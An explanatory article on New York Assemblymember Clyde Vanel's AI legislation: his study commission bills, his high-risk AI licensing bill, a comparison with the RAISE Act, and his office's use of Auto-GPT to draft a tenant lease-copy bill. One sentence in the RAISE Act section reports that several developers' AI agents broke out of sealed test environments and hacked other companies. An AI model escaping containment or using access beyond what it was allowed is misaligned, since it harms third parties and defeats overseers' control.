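# Clyde Vanel's work on artificial intelligence in the New York State Assembly

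## Who is Clyde Vanel, and what does he think government should do about AI?

Clyde Vanel is a Democrat who represents the 33rd district, in Queens, in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. He has sponsored bills on artificial intelligence since the 2017–2018 session. The earliest proposed a commission to study the subject, and one of them became law in 2019. In 2023 he introduced the licensing bill, which would require a state license for high-risk AI systems, and the lease-copy bill, a small measure for tenants that his office used an AI agent to research and draft. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal. His later bills concern chatbots and generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. Both houses passed one of these later bills, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed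 it in November 2026.

Vanel won his seat on November 8, 2016, on his third attempt. Barbara Clark, the incumbent who had beaten him in the 2010 and 2012 Democratic primaries, died that year, and he won the five-way primary to succeed her with 32 percent of the vote. About three quarters of the district's registered voters are Democrats, so any competition he faces tends to come in the primary. In the June 2026 primary he won 71 percent against Oster Bryan, who had also run against him in his three previous contested primaries. Bryan stayed in the race as the Working Families Party candidate, and Vanel won the general election on November 3 with 91.5 percent.

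Vanel is an intellectual property lawyer by profession. His official biography on the New York State Assembly website describes a practice in intellectual property and business law and an online service for trademark filings. He was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Science & Technology Law* as a law student at Boston University. He belongs to the AI Policy Forum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and lectures on AI and cryptocurrency.

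Vanel chairs the Assembly's Banks Committee and its Subcommittee on Internet and New Technology. He has held the technology post longer. *Assemblymember Clyde Vanel*, an earlier biography from the Business Council of New York State, lists him as chair of the internet subcommittee and of the Committee on Oversight, Analysis and Investigations. The Speaker appoints committee chairs, so his posts for 2027–2028 depend on the new Assembly that meets in January.

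### How a New York bill becomes law

The member who introduces a bill becomes its prime sponsor and is responsible for advancing it. The bill receives a number, with an A for the Assembly or an S for the Senate, and goes to a standing committee, which can send it toward the floor or take no action. A member of the other house usually sponsors a companion bill, because both houses must pass identical text before it can go to the governor, who signs or vetoes it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto. A legislature lasts two years. Under the New York State Assembly's *Rules of the Assembly*, committees may take up bills carried over from the odd-numbered year into the even-numbered one, but a bill that hasn't passed by the end of the second year expires, and its sponsor must reintroduce it under a new number.

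Most bills that fail do so in committee. Rules that the New York State Assembly (2005) considered two decades ago required a standing committee with 50 or more pending bills to meet at least once that month during most of the session, which gives some idea of the backlog. The committee had to consider legislation when it met, but it didn't have to vote on any particular bill.

Vanel's subcommittee can study AI, advise on it and draw attention to it, but the decision to send a bill toward the floor belongs to the standing committee. Under the Assembly rule set out in the New York State Senate's *Sub-committees* (2014), a subcommittee consists of at least three members of a standing committee, including at least one from the minority party, and the standing committee's chair may ask it to report back by a certain date. The 2005 text lists "analysis and recommendations" on a bill among the possible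 subjects of such a report. The Assembly's rules also allow subcommittees for special studies and investigations. The Assembly sent Vanel's 2019 commission bill to the Committee on Governmental Operations and his 2023 commission bill to the Committee on Science and Technology, and he chaired neither. He does chair a standing committee, Banks, but it covers a different subject. His influence on AI law comes mostly from writing bills and finding votes for them, as any member can.

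### What he wants from government

Vanel gave the fullest statement of his general views in an October 2023 interview with City & State New York, *AI can be used to provide better services for New Yorkers*. He had introduced the lease-copy bill a few months earlier, and he defended that exercise by arguing that people who make policy on a technology should use it. "One of the things we have to do," he said of new technology, is "to wrestle with it, try it." He wanted to find out whether the program could do his own job, and so get some sense of what it might mean for white-collar and blue-collar workers and for the creative economy. He pointed out that language models had been open to the general public for less than a year and that people were still working out their consequences.

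A legislator who has watched a model succeed and fail will probably ask better questions at a hearing than one who has only read about it. But a single drafting exercise is a weak basis for policy, because it shows how a program handles one kind of task on one occasion, not what happens to employment when thousands of firms adopt it. Vanel had not repeated the experiment by October, though he said he meant to use the tools more.

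Perhaps for this reason he did not want legislators to settle the rules by themselves. When City & State New York asked about his plan for a state task force (the 2023 commission bill), he said its value lay in bringing industry, academics, policymakers and "futurist ethicists" together to work out the proper guardrails. He wanted those guardrails to allow growth and innovation with as little harm as possible. Nearly everyone in the AI debate could agree with that aim, but they disagree about rules that prevent some harm and also slow a company down. He did not say in the interview which he would prioritize in such cases, and his bills are a better guide to that than his general remarks.

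He sees the state as a user of AI as well as its regulator. When asked how New York might use the technology in future, he said it already did, citing the cameras that catch speeding drivers and red-light runners, the disappearance of toll booth operators, and New York City's coming program to ticket loud vehicles and construction sites with noise-detecting cameras. This is a broad definition of AI. A camera that reads a license plate has little in common with a language model that drafts a statute, and rules suited to one may be useless for the other. But the examples explain why he resists treating AI as something new that government could keep out. He presented these systems as a way to serve New Yorkers better, though he acknowledged that drivers were furious about the tickets and that the end of the toll booth job "has implications also."

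Vanel mostly warns of near-term dangers from AI. In the 2023 interview he spoke of its implications for society, ethics, productivity and the workforce. In 2019, when the state set up its first AI commission, he told Newsday that New York should prepare to benefit from the new jobs but that "ethical, moral and privacy issues" had to be at the forefront. During that year's debate, legislators also raised the question of liability for accidents and crimes, asking whether a robot's builder, owner or designer would be responsible if it killed someone. Vanel commented, "It's not too far from us."

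He didn't raise the possibility of a large-scale catastrophe, or of AI systems that people can no longer control, in either place. The closest remark in the 2019 coverage came from his Senate partner, Diane Savino of Staten Island, who chaired the Senate's technology committee. She said "We cannot fear a future in which machines evolve beyond humans," and took this as a reason to study the matter early. Vanel's licensing bill, from the same year as the City & State New York interview, goes well beyond his interviews by addressing systems able to do significant harm to people, infrastructure, governance or the environment.

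By 2025 his attention had moved to AI companions. That June he appeared on a panel at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, on whether policymakers should regulate relationships between people and AI. ITIF's *Clyde Vanel* lists the event's topics as the benefits and risks of AI companions, the early research on them, and how policy could support "responsible innovation."

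### The study commissions

Vanel's first AI bill, A8821, would have created a temporary state commission on how to regulate artificial intelligence, robotics and automation. It expired with the 2017–2018 session, and he reintroduced it as A1746 on January 16, 2019. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A1746C* (2019) shows that 25 other Assembly members joined him this time, including Republicans such as Ed Ra, who now leads the party in the chamber. The C marks the bill's third amendment. Savino carried the companion bill, S3971, and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed her version, S3971-B, on July 24, 2019, as chapter 110 of that year's laws.

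The January text gave the commission seven questions to study:

- what New York law already covered AI, robotics and automation;
- which rules in other states had worked, and whether they would work in New York;
- who should bear criminal and civil liability when a machine equipped with AI breaks the law;
- how the technology would affect employment;
- how it would affect the acquisition and disclosure of confidential information;
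- whether to restrict its use in weapons;
- what any proposed rules would do to the technology industry.

The commission could also study issues outside this list. Vanel already had the concerns he still voiced in 2023. The list includes work and privacy, and its last question is another version of his worry about growth.

Vanel's January draft provided for 11 members, and the commission that Cuomo signed into law had 13. According to Newsday, the governor would choose five, the Senate majority leader and the Assembly speaker two each, and the Republican leaders of the two houses one each. The chancellors of the two public university systems, SUNY and CUNY, would each name one more, and legislators may well have added these two seats after the January draft. The governor thus had the most appointments but not a majority. The commission would report its findings and recommendations to the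 governor and the legislature, and it had no power to make rules. Cuomo said the aim was to understand the "capabilities and potential pitfalls" of AI and advise on how to get the most out of it.

It is unclear whether the appointing officials ever filled the commission's 13 seats, or whether it met or issued a report. Vanel's later actions suggest that it did not get far. On February 27, 2023, he introduced A4969. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A4969* (2023) describes a commission of the same name and size, and repeats the seven questions of January 2019 almost word for word. An eighth question concerned the use of AI in the public sector, and it may also date from 2019, because Newsday mentioned public services among the first commission's subjects. The 2019 law was temporary and provided for its own repeal, so a new commission needed a new law. But Vanel would probably not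 have asked all seven questions again if he already had answers to them, and in October 2023 he was still talking about guardrails as something for experts to work out.

The Senate approved the second bill, A4969, by 62 votes to 0. Unanimous support is easier to win for a bill that, like this one, imposes no duty on any company. When Vanel gave the City & State New York interview, the bill was on Hochul's desk, and he hoped she would sign it before the December 31 deadline. She vetoed it on November 17, 2023, in veto memo 51, probably because it came without funding. She rejected 32 bills for that reason in a joint message, and A4969 appears to have been one of them. If so, we can infer little about her view of AI from the veto, since she would have vetoed an unfunded commission on another subject too. The legislature did not override the veto, even though the Senate's vote had been far above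 two thirds.

The case for a commission was fairly strong in 2019. Few legislators knew much about the technology, and liability is a hard question because courts have to fit a machine's act into law written for people and ordinary products. A commission with members from both parties and the universities could have studied other states' experience before New York wrote rules it might regret. Study is especially useful to someone who, like Vanel, wants to protect growth, because a badly written rule can drive away a useful product without preventing any harm.

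However, studying AI before regulating it causes delay. The list of questions from January 2019 was reused in February 2023 without any mention of language models or generative AI, even though ChatGPT was already on the market. If a commission starts from an old list, spends a year or more on it, and then sends recommendations to a legislature that must still pass a bill, those recommendations will often describe outdated technology. Some rules also don't need such preparation. Newsday reported that at the time of the 2019 signing, the legislature already had two narrower bills on facial recognition before it. One would stop the state from retaining the images, and the other would keep landlords from using them on prospective tenants. Legislators could judge those proposals without first agreeing on how to regulate robotics in general.

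Vanel seems to have reached a similar conclusion in practice. He kept arguing for study, but he introduced the licensing bill the same year he asked for the second commission, without waiting for a commission to recommend it.

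## What would his licensing bill require of AI developers?

Vanel's licensing bill, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, would forbid anyone to operate a high-risk AI system in New York without a license from the secretary of state. He introduced it alone on October 27, 2023, three weeks before Hochul vetoed his second study commission. The New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary* lists three colleagues who later joined him: Alicia Hyndman, Dana Levenberg and Jacob Blumencranz, the only Republican among the sponsors.

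The bill, A8195, went to the Committee on Science and Technology and returned there in January 2024. Plural Policy's *A 8195* records no votes on the bill, which expired with that legislature. Vanel reintroduced it as A3356 on January 27, 2025, with the same three colleagues. The last action listed in Legilist's *A 3356* is its return to the same committee on January 7, 2026. It will expire again at the end of the year. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* shows no companion bill in the Senate. The New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025) differs from its *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023) mainly in section numbers and pronouns.

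### Which systems need a license

The bill defines an advanced AI system as any application or software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence." Such a system is high-risk if its capabilities can significantly harm people's liberty, finances, privacy, or physical or emotional interests, or if it has significant implications for governance, infrastructure or the environment. The category includes, at a minimum, systems designed to:

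- cause material harm to people, wildlife or the environment;
- manage or significantly influence health care, including diagnosis, treatment plans and the storage of patient records;
- operate or guide vehicles, aircraft or other transport that would probably endanger people or the environment if it malfunctioned;
- profile people psychologically to target advertising, predict behavior or manipulate what users experience;
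- manage, control or create critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply;
- facilitate, control or significantly affect financial systems, including stock trading and credit scoring;
- assist, replace or augment human decisions in law enforcement, the courts, the legislature or any government agency;
- enable advanced surveillance;
- use or develop autonomous weapons that can do harm without meaningful human intervention;
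- decode or interpret neural or cognitive activity.

This list is broader than the word "designed" suggests, because the bill covers design "directly or indirectly, on purpose or without purpose." The bill sets no threshold for computing power, development cost or revenue. A model trained on a laptop would need a license if clinics used it to suggest diagnoses, but a very large model that could do no significant harm would not.

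The operator, meaning the person who distributes the system and controls its development, would have to get the license. If the source code is publicly accessible, the operator is the platform that hosts it. A site like GitHub would be the operator of diagnostic software that a volunteer posted there. Code counts as publicly accessible even if users must pay for it or accept restrictions on its use.

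### What the operator must do

A developer registers a system by applying for a license. The application names the company's officers and ethics board members and describes the system's known uses. A company with several high-risk systems needs a supplemental license for each one. The secretary can refuse a license if the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" do not command the community's confidence. This standard concerns the applicant's trustworthiness and could apply equally to a lender. The bill sets no performance test for the system itself, such as a maximum error rate, and no deadline for the secretary's decision.

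If the secretary suspects that an unregistered system qualifies, the secretary can order its creators to stop developing it and block access to it until a hearing settles the matter. A developer who knowingly fails to register can face fines and a ban on future licenses.

Most developers could build and test a system without a license, because the requirement applies to systems in use. The exception is autonomous weapons, which would require a license to develop. Their developers would also have to write to the secretary before active work begins, naming everyone involved and explaining how they will reduce the risks. The secretary could order them to stop.

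Every operator must have an ethics and risk management board of at least five people. The company's officers and directors cannot serve on it, but ordinary employees apparently can, so the board need not be fully independent. Each year the board must report to the secretary on every possible use of the system, however unlikely, with a risk assessment and a plan to address each risk. This is a lot of work for a narrow product and, if taken literally, impossible for a general-purpose language model, since nobody can list everything that people might do with one. The report must also cover the past year's failures and any conflicts of interest. A board member who misrepresents the risks commits a misdemeanor.

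The secretary would periodically review each system's source code and results, and could make binding recommendations after consulting the operator about what is feasible. An operator who wanted to modify or upgrade the code would need the secretary's consent before using the new version. The secretary would have 30 business days to decide and could take 30 more, and the change would be approved if the secretary did not respond in time. A rewrite of the code would get a fuller review of up to 180 business days (more than eight months), which the secretary could extend by another 180 days. Minor "updates" would need no approval.

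The system must produce a log every time it operates, and the operator must keep the logs for ten years, along with a backup of every version. The operator must also report malfunctions that harmed someone or could have, and must have internal controls that can "safely and indefinitely" stop the system within a reasonable time. Vanel included this shutdown requirement in the 2023 bill. Three years later, Hochul said the state could investigate an AI "kill switch," and a bill in Congress would require developers to be able to shut their systems down (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

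### The code of conduct, the bans and the penalties

Part C of the bill is a code of conduct with nine principles: respect, equity, accountability, care, trust, inclusivity, oversight, notice and safety. It would bind everyone who develops or operates a high-risk system, with or without a license. Some of the principles are fairly concrete, such as meaningful human oversight. Others would be hard to enforce. For example, a company can't be sure whether a court would find that its product "unduly" influences people.

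Part D bans five kinds of system outright:

- systems that use subliminal techniques, or exploit a group's vulnerabilities, to distort behavior in ways likely to cause harm;
- systems that inflict physical or emotional harm without a valid law enforcement or self-defense purpose;
- systems that predict what people will do and act on the prediction in a way that infringes their liberty or their emotional, psychological or financial interests without legal justification;
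- systems that obtain, keep or spread sensitive data in violation of privacy, security or hacking laws;
- autonomous weapons without meaningful human supervision or control.

The secretary can authorize a banned system after a public hearing if the state alone will develop and use it, or if the state oversees it substantially and continuously. A private company could license very few autonomous weapons, since the high-risk category and the ban describe nearly the same weapons. The bans are based on a legislative finding that once the source code of such a system exists, people outside New York and the United States may obtain it, and no law can then prevent its misuse. This is also a reason to worry about the state exception, because someone could steal the state's code too.

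The most serious penalties concern prohibited systems and the spread of code. Anyone at a company who knowingly operates a prohibited system commits a class D felony and owes a civil penalty equal to the earnings from it or the damage it caused, whichever is greater. The bill also makes it a crime to "uncontain" a high-risk system, which means letting so many people copy critical parts of its source code that nobody can practically control its use. This is a class E felony if willful and a class A misdemeanor if negligent. For prohibited and financial systems, even negligence is a class C felony, the most serious of these charges. A careless engineer at a credit-scoring company could face a more serious charge than an executive who knowingly operated a banned weapon. The bill doesn't explain why it treats financial systems more harshly than power grids, and the cross-reference that creates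 this difference may be a drafting mistake. People who didn't know of the risk are exempt.

For other violations the usual sanction is a civil penalty of up to the amount gained or the damage done, whichever is greater.

### An example: a diagnostic model for hospitals

A company in Buffalo that sold hospitals a model for reading chest scans and suggesting diagnoses would need a license whatever its size, because diagnosis is on the list. It could develop and test the model without giving notice, because it doesn't make weapons. Before any hospital used the model on patients, the company would have to recruit its five board members, apply, pay a fee and wait for a decision.

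Once it has the license, the company posts it in its office and on its website. The company logs every scan the model reads and keeps each log for ten years. A hospital's records software that connects to the model needs a certificate showing that it meets cybersecurity standards. The board writes its annual report, and the secretary examines the code from time to time. If the model starts missing tumors, the company must notify the department, and it must be able to switch the model off. If the model works much worse for one ethnic group, the company may have violated the equity principle. The bans would apply only if the model did something like obtain patient records illegally. An employee who carelessly let the code spread beyond anyone's control could face a misdemeanor charge.

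Two years later the company retrains the model on newer scans. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its diagnosis for a given scan, but not the program that people wrote. The bill doesn't mention weights or define "source code," a term programmers normally use for instructions written by people. Under that definition, the company hasn't changed its source code and needs no approval, even though the model may now give the same patient a different diagnosis.

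If weights do count as source code, the wait depends on how the change is classified. Retraining alters how the system makes decisions, so it is a modification, which requires a wait of 30 business days. If the model has also learned to detect another disease, the change is an upgrade, with the same wait. A very extensive retraining might amount to a rewrite. But the company could also call it an update, because the exemption for updates includes any change intended to improve performance, which is usually why companies retrain models. Depending on the reading, the company could release the new model at once or have to wait 14 months.

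The same gap affects the crime of uncontaining code. A language model's source code is usually of little value without its weights, but someone who has the weights can often run the model with freely available software. If weights don't count as source code, the bill may not cover the most serious kind of leak. The department could try to settle this through regulation, but a court might hesitate to convict someone of a felony based on an agency's broad definition. The legislature could fix the problem with a sentence or two. Vanel did not change the wording when he reintroduced the bill in 2025.

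### Is licensing a good way to regulate AI?

The bill has never come to a vote and seems to have attracted little published criticism, so the case against it has to rest mostly on its wording and on what critics have written about other AI laws.

The bill's most obvious problem is its breadth. Software that stores patient records, chooses advertisements or helps a town clerk sort permit applications could need a license. So could Auto-GPT, the AI agent that Vanel's office used for the lease-copy bill, since it assisted decisions in the legislature. The department couldn't drop any of the ten kinds, because the bill makes them a minimum. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to govern AI applications with each industry's existing laws. For the company in Buffalo, this approach would leave oversight of diagnosis to regulators who know medicine. In the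 R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition of trade groups and think tanks made a similar argument against a different New York bill.

On the other hand, the harm AI does often depends on how it is used rather than on its size, and a small model can misread a scan as badly as a large one. Existing law also tends to work after the harm has happened. A lawsuit can compensate a patient for a missed tumor, but prior approval might have kept the bad model out of the hospital. The argument for prior approval is weaker for this license because the secretary approves the applicant's character and need not test the model.

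The costs would fall hardest on small companies. Fees would vary with the size of the business, but the requirements for an ethics board, annual report and logs would not, and a startup with four employees would need a board larger than its staff. Large companies can spread these costs over many products, so the bill could protect them from competitors. A misdiagnosis is just as dangerous to a patient when the company responsible is small, which is a good reason to keep basic testing and incident reports for everyone, but a much weaker reason to require an inventory of every conceivable use.

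The rule on open-source hosting looks unworkable. Users usually download a diagnostic program from a platform and run it on their own computers, where the platform can't log its operation or shut it down. A platform facing these duties would probably remove the program. The National Law Review reported a related complaint about another New York bill, that holding developers liable for other people's uses discourages them from making models freely available. Vanel's bill goes further by placing the duties on a host that may have had no part in the development. The rule has a purpose, since the author of public code may be anonymous or abroad, and nobody can recall code once thousands of people have copied it. Requiring hosts to remove specific dangerous systems when notified would serve that purpose while burdening hosts much less.

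The Department of State probably couldn't do the work, which would require people able to review the code of medical, financial, transport and weapons systems. An advisory council would help, with the secretary as chair, four members from the AI industry and 11 state officials, but the bill reserves no seat for an independent researcher, and the council's advice on licenses isn't binding. The bill also refers several times to a "director" without saying which office that is. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough when labs must evaluate their internal models. The same question applies to this bill. License fees would have to cover the full cost of the program, so the department could hire experts if it could find them. If it couldn't, new licenses and rewrites would be delayed, while ordinary modifications would win approval by default without much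 scrutiny.

These requirements are hard to reconcile with the bill's opening findings, which warn against "excessive and burdensome regulations" and call for "non-intrusive safeguards." State inspection of source code is intrusive by any ordinary standard. Vanel could reply that some harms are irreversible, and that a rule that applies only after such a harm is useless. That is a good argument for licensing autonomous weapons or systems that control a power grid, but not for licensing targeted advertising. The bill would be easier to defend if it covered only three or four of its ten categories.

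### The RAISE Act

New York's law on the most powerful models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes a different approach from Vanel's bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the act, and Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows. The table compares Vanel's bill with the amended version (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

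| | Licensing bill (A3356) | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Operators of high-risk systems, whatever their size | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Ethics board, code reviews, approval of changes, logs, shutdown controls | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 72 hours |
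| Permission before release | Yes | No |
| Penalties | Civil penalties, misdemeanors and felonies | Civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

One part of the RAISE Act resembles a license. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer cannot operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the law does not let the state refuse a model because it is unsafe. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) mentions a stronger rule that was at issue during the negotiations, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm, but the final law does not include it.

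Other states have also stopped short of licensing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The idea of review before release persists at the federal level. In July, Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) described a voluntary scheme, though it was unclear how voluntary it would be.

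The RAISE Act also covers a risk that Vanel's bill mostly misses. Spangler reported that several developers' AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Vanel's license applies to systems in use, so it probably would not have covered those tests. The RAISE Act, however, requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. It does not cover the company in Buffalo. Project DISCO, a technology policy site, criticized an earlier version of the act for placing every obligation on frontier developers, and the final law still does not protect a hospital that buys a small diagnostic model.

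## What happened when his office had an AI write a bill?

In the spring of 2023, Vanel's office told Auto-GPT, an early AI agent, to find a gap in New York law and write a bill to fill it. The result was A6896, which would give tenants the right to a copy of their lease. It has never come to a vote, and most of the attention it received was about how the office produced it.

### The experiment

Vanel's legislative director, Tyler Fritzhand, described the procedure to Fast Company, and Gizmodo's *NY Lawmaker Uses AI to Write Housing Bill* repeats his account. Staff told Auto-GPT to research New York law, find something missing, and write a bill and the memo justifying it. They set some parameters and let the program run, which took a few hours and cost a few dollars.

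Auto-GPT does most of the prompting itself, whereas a chatbot like ChatGPT waits for a new message after each answer. The user gives Auto-GPT a goal, and it prompts a language model to break the goal into steps and choose the first. It carries out that step, perhaps by searching the web or saving text to a file, then sends the result back to the model to get the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the goal as met or the user stops the program. For Vanel's task, the steps might have been searching for summaries of New York statutes, listing possible gaps, picking one and drafting the text. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if an early search misses a statute, the finished bill may duplicate it.

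Vanel's staff still shaped the bill. Vanel said that they had to refine their first, very broad question about gaps in state law, according to City & State's *New York Assembly member claims to have introduced the first bill written*. The program also produced several bills, including one meant to fix loopholes in the gun laws, which Fritzhand found too wonky. The office picked the lease bill from these drafts and then edited it. Without the program's original output, it is hard to tell how much the editing changed.

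Vanel introduced the bill on May 8, 2023, as Open States' *A 6896* (2023) shows. He publicized it in July in a press release in which he asked whether lawmakers should worry about technology replacing them.

### The bill and its disclosure

The bill would add one section to the state's Real Property Law. A landlord would have to give a residential tenant a copy of the lease within 30 calendar days of a written request, unless the tenant asked more than twice in a calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6511* (2025), the reintroduced version, sets out this requirement in one sentence.

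Tenants are most likely to need their lease during a dispute, for example over a deposit or a repair, when landlords are least likely to help. But the bill has no penalty for landlords who ignore a request for a copy, and it names no agency that would take a tenant's complaint. A tenant might persuade a judge to order the landlord to comply, but few people would go to court to get a copy of a lease. The bill also doesn't specify whether the landlord can charge for the copy.

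The office attached an "AI disclosure," which Gizmodo printed in full. According to the disclosure, AI researched and wrote the bill and its memo, and people checked them for accuracy and refined the language. The office promised to put the same notice on every bill that it has AI research and draft "without significant human intervention."

That last condition makes the promise fairly weak. If an aide asked a model for a first draft and then rewrote half of it, the office could reasonably decide that the bill needed no notice. Even A6896 is a borderline case, given the staff's work on it. So if one of Vanel's other bills has no notice, we can infer little about whether AI helped write it.

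### Was it the first bill written by AI?

Massachusetts legislators filed AI-drafted bills more than three months before A6896, which several people have described as the first bill written by AI. State senator Barry Finegold filed one of them, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023), on January 20, 2023. It would have required companies with large generative AI models to register with the attorney general, assess their models' risks and make it possible to identify AI-written text. Its last section disclosed that ChatGPT had helped with the drafting and assigned any errors to the human authors. Finegold's disclosure came before Vanel's, which City & State called "likely first-of-its-kind," but Finegold's contained no promise about future bills.

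In WBZ NewsRadio's *Mass State Legislators Use ChatGPT To Write Bill About Regulating AI Tech*, Finegold explained that his staff had to give ChatGPT the main ideas, including the role of the attorney general, the risk assessments and the protection against plagiarism. He estimated that the program got them 70 percent of the way. Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills* reports that it defined a key term and expanded the operating standards. It also refused some requests, stopped halfway through others and couldn't fully follow the format of a Massachusetts law. Finegold's bill didn't pass in that form. LegiScan's *Drafted with the help of ChatGPT to regulate generative artificial intelligence models* (2023) records that it accompanied a new draft in December.

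State representative Josh Cutler's bill, also filed that January, is a closer precedent. It sought to regulate the use of AI in mental health services, and Cutler said ChatGPT had generated it from "a very brief query."

On January 26, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a House resolution that ChatGPT had written. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the prompt, which told ChatGPT that it was Lieu and asked for a comprehensive resolution supporting congressional attention to AI. The result was 168 words long, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023), and Lieu told TIME that he didn't need to edit it. People therefore contributed less to Lieu's text than to Vanel's. But the resolution only expressed the House's support for a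 general aim and would not have changed any law.

Vanel's bill was not the first written wholly or largely by AI. Finegold and Lieu had earlier asked AI for text on subjects they chose, while Vanel's office asked the program what the subject should be. His may well have been the first bill of that kind, but this is hard to establish because legislators don't have to disclose their use of AI.

The choice of subject was also more interesting to test than the drafting. Staff at the New York legislature's bill drafting commission can turn a member's idea into statutory language, but deciding which problems deserve a law is much more the member's own job.

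### Was the idea nowhere online?

The program's idea impressed Vanel most. In October 2023 he told City & State New York that the program had identified a gap "not on the internet or anywhere," and that no data, laws or articles had stated it explicitly. But that July, he hadn't known whether the idea came from other states' laws.

Other states' laws are a plausible source for the bill. Section 1962 of California's Civil Code requires a landlord to give the tenant a copy of the lease within 15 days of signing and, once a year, another copy within 15 days of a request. Justia's *2005 California Civil Code Sections 1961-1962.7* (2005) contains the same rule, so the rule was at least 18 years old when Vanel introduced his bill. Washington State has had a similar rule since 2011. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 59.18.065* (2023), tenants get a signed copy and can ask for one free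 replacement during the tenancy.

New York already had part of the rule too. Counsel Stack's *§ 10. Regulations* reproduces a section of the state's Emergency Tenant Protection Act, which covers many rent-regulated apartments. That section requires the owner to give the tenant a fully signed copy of each new or renewal lease within 30 days of receiving the tenant's signed version. It doesn't help a tenant who later loses the copy, and it doesn't apply to unregulated apartments, so there was a gap in the law, though a smaller one than Vanel implied.

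Vanel could still be right in a narrow sense, since perhaps nobody had written that New York lacked this particular rule. People seldom write about laws that don't exist, so someone has to compare statutes to notice what is missing. A program that does this for a few dollars is useful, but comparing statutes is different from thinking of something new. We also can't tell whether Auto-GPT compared them, since the model could have learned the California rule from its training data and repeated it.

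If Vanel's bill did draw on California's law, it left out some of the best parts. In California, a landlord who no longer has the lease must give the tenant a written statement saying so, with contact and payment details. A tenant with an oral agreement is entitled to a similar statement. The New York State Senate's text of the bill covers neither situation.

### What critics said, and how Vanel replied

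Many of the critics thought the bill addressed the wrong problem. Linda Rosenthal, who chaired the Assembly Housing Committee, where the bill went, told the New York Times that the AI had failed to identify what the housing crisis was about, and that people were certainly not clamoring for a law to make landlords send them their leases. Yahoo's *AI Was Used To Address Housing Crisis* collects her remarks and those of two tenant lawyers. James Fishman pointed out that without enforcement the bill would help only tenants whose landlords were willing to comply. Ellen Davidson of the nonprofit Legal Aid Society called it "a perfectly fine piece of drafting" about an issue nobody seemed to have raised. Gizmodo was harsher and compared the bill with "good cause" eviction legislation, which would have limited the rent increases that force tenants out and which the legislature had rejected that year.

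Vanel's office reportedly knew that lease copies weren't a priority for tenant groups but thought the AI had caught something people had missed. Vanel conceded, "It's not the Magna Carta." Phil Siegel, founder of the organization CAPTRS, blamed the prompt and told Yahoo that asking about tenants' ten main concerns would have been more likely to produce a useful answer.

Siegel is probably right that the prompt was at fault. A search for gaps in the law will find many that exist because few people need a law there. But someone who directs the program to tenants' worst problems has already made much of the choice, so that prompt would be a weaker test of whether AI can do a legislator's job. Davidson's verdict that the program drafted well enough but chose badly seems fair for this one trial.

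Some of Vanel's colleagues objected that voters elect people, not computer programs, and that people should write the bills. Vanel replied that he doesn't write bills without a word processor either. The comparison is weak because a word processor doesn't suggest which law to pass. He had a stronger answer when the interviewer asked about advocacy groups that hand legislators finished bills. Vanel said he doesn't accept such bills, but colleagues who do have no grounds for objecting to ChatGPT. This analogy is also imperfect, since a legislator can ask a lobbyist why a clause is there and guess at the client's interests, while Vanel could not find out where Auto-GPT had got its idea.

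He also argued that any bill, even one from Mars, would still have to pass every vote and get the governor's signature. This is a good reply to the fear that programs will make law on their own, and his bill's failure to get out of committee supports it. The argument is less reassuring for long bills, whoever writes them. Anyone can check a one-sentence bill, but few legislators will read 60 pages closely enough to find a wrong definition.

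Disclosure helps with this because colleagues then know where to check more carefully. Vanel said he had made sure to credit the AI and that legislatures would need rules on authorship and citation, much as schools were developing their own.

### AI in lawmaking since 2023

A6896 went back to the Housing Committee in January 2024 and expired at the end of that year. Vanel reintroduced it as A6511 on March 5, 2025. The New York State Assembly's *A06511 Summary* lists no cosponsors and no companion bill in the Senate. The last action recorded in BillTrack50's *NY A06511* (2025) is another referral to Housing on January 7, 2026. This bill too will expire at the end of 2026.

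The printed text of A6511 has no AI disclosure, although the office may have put one in the accompanying memo. It's unclear whether Vanel's office has had an AI draft another bill since his October 2023 interview.

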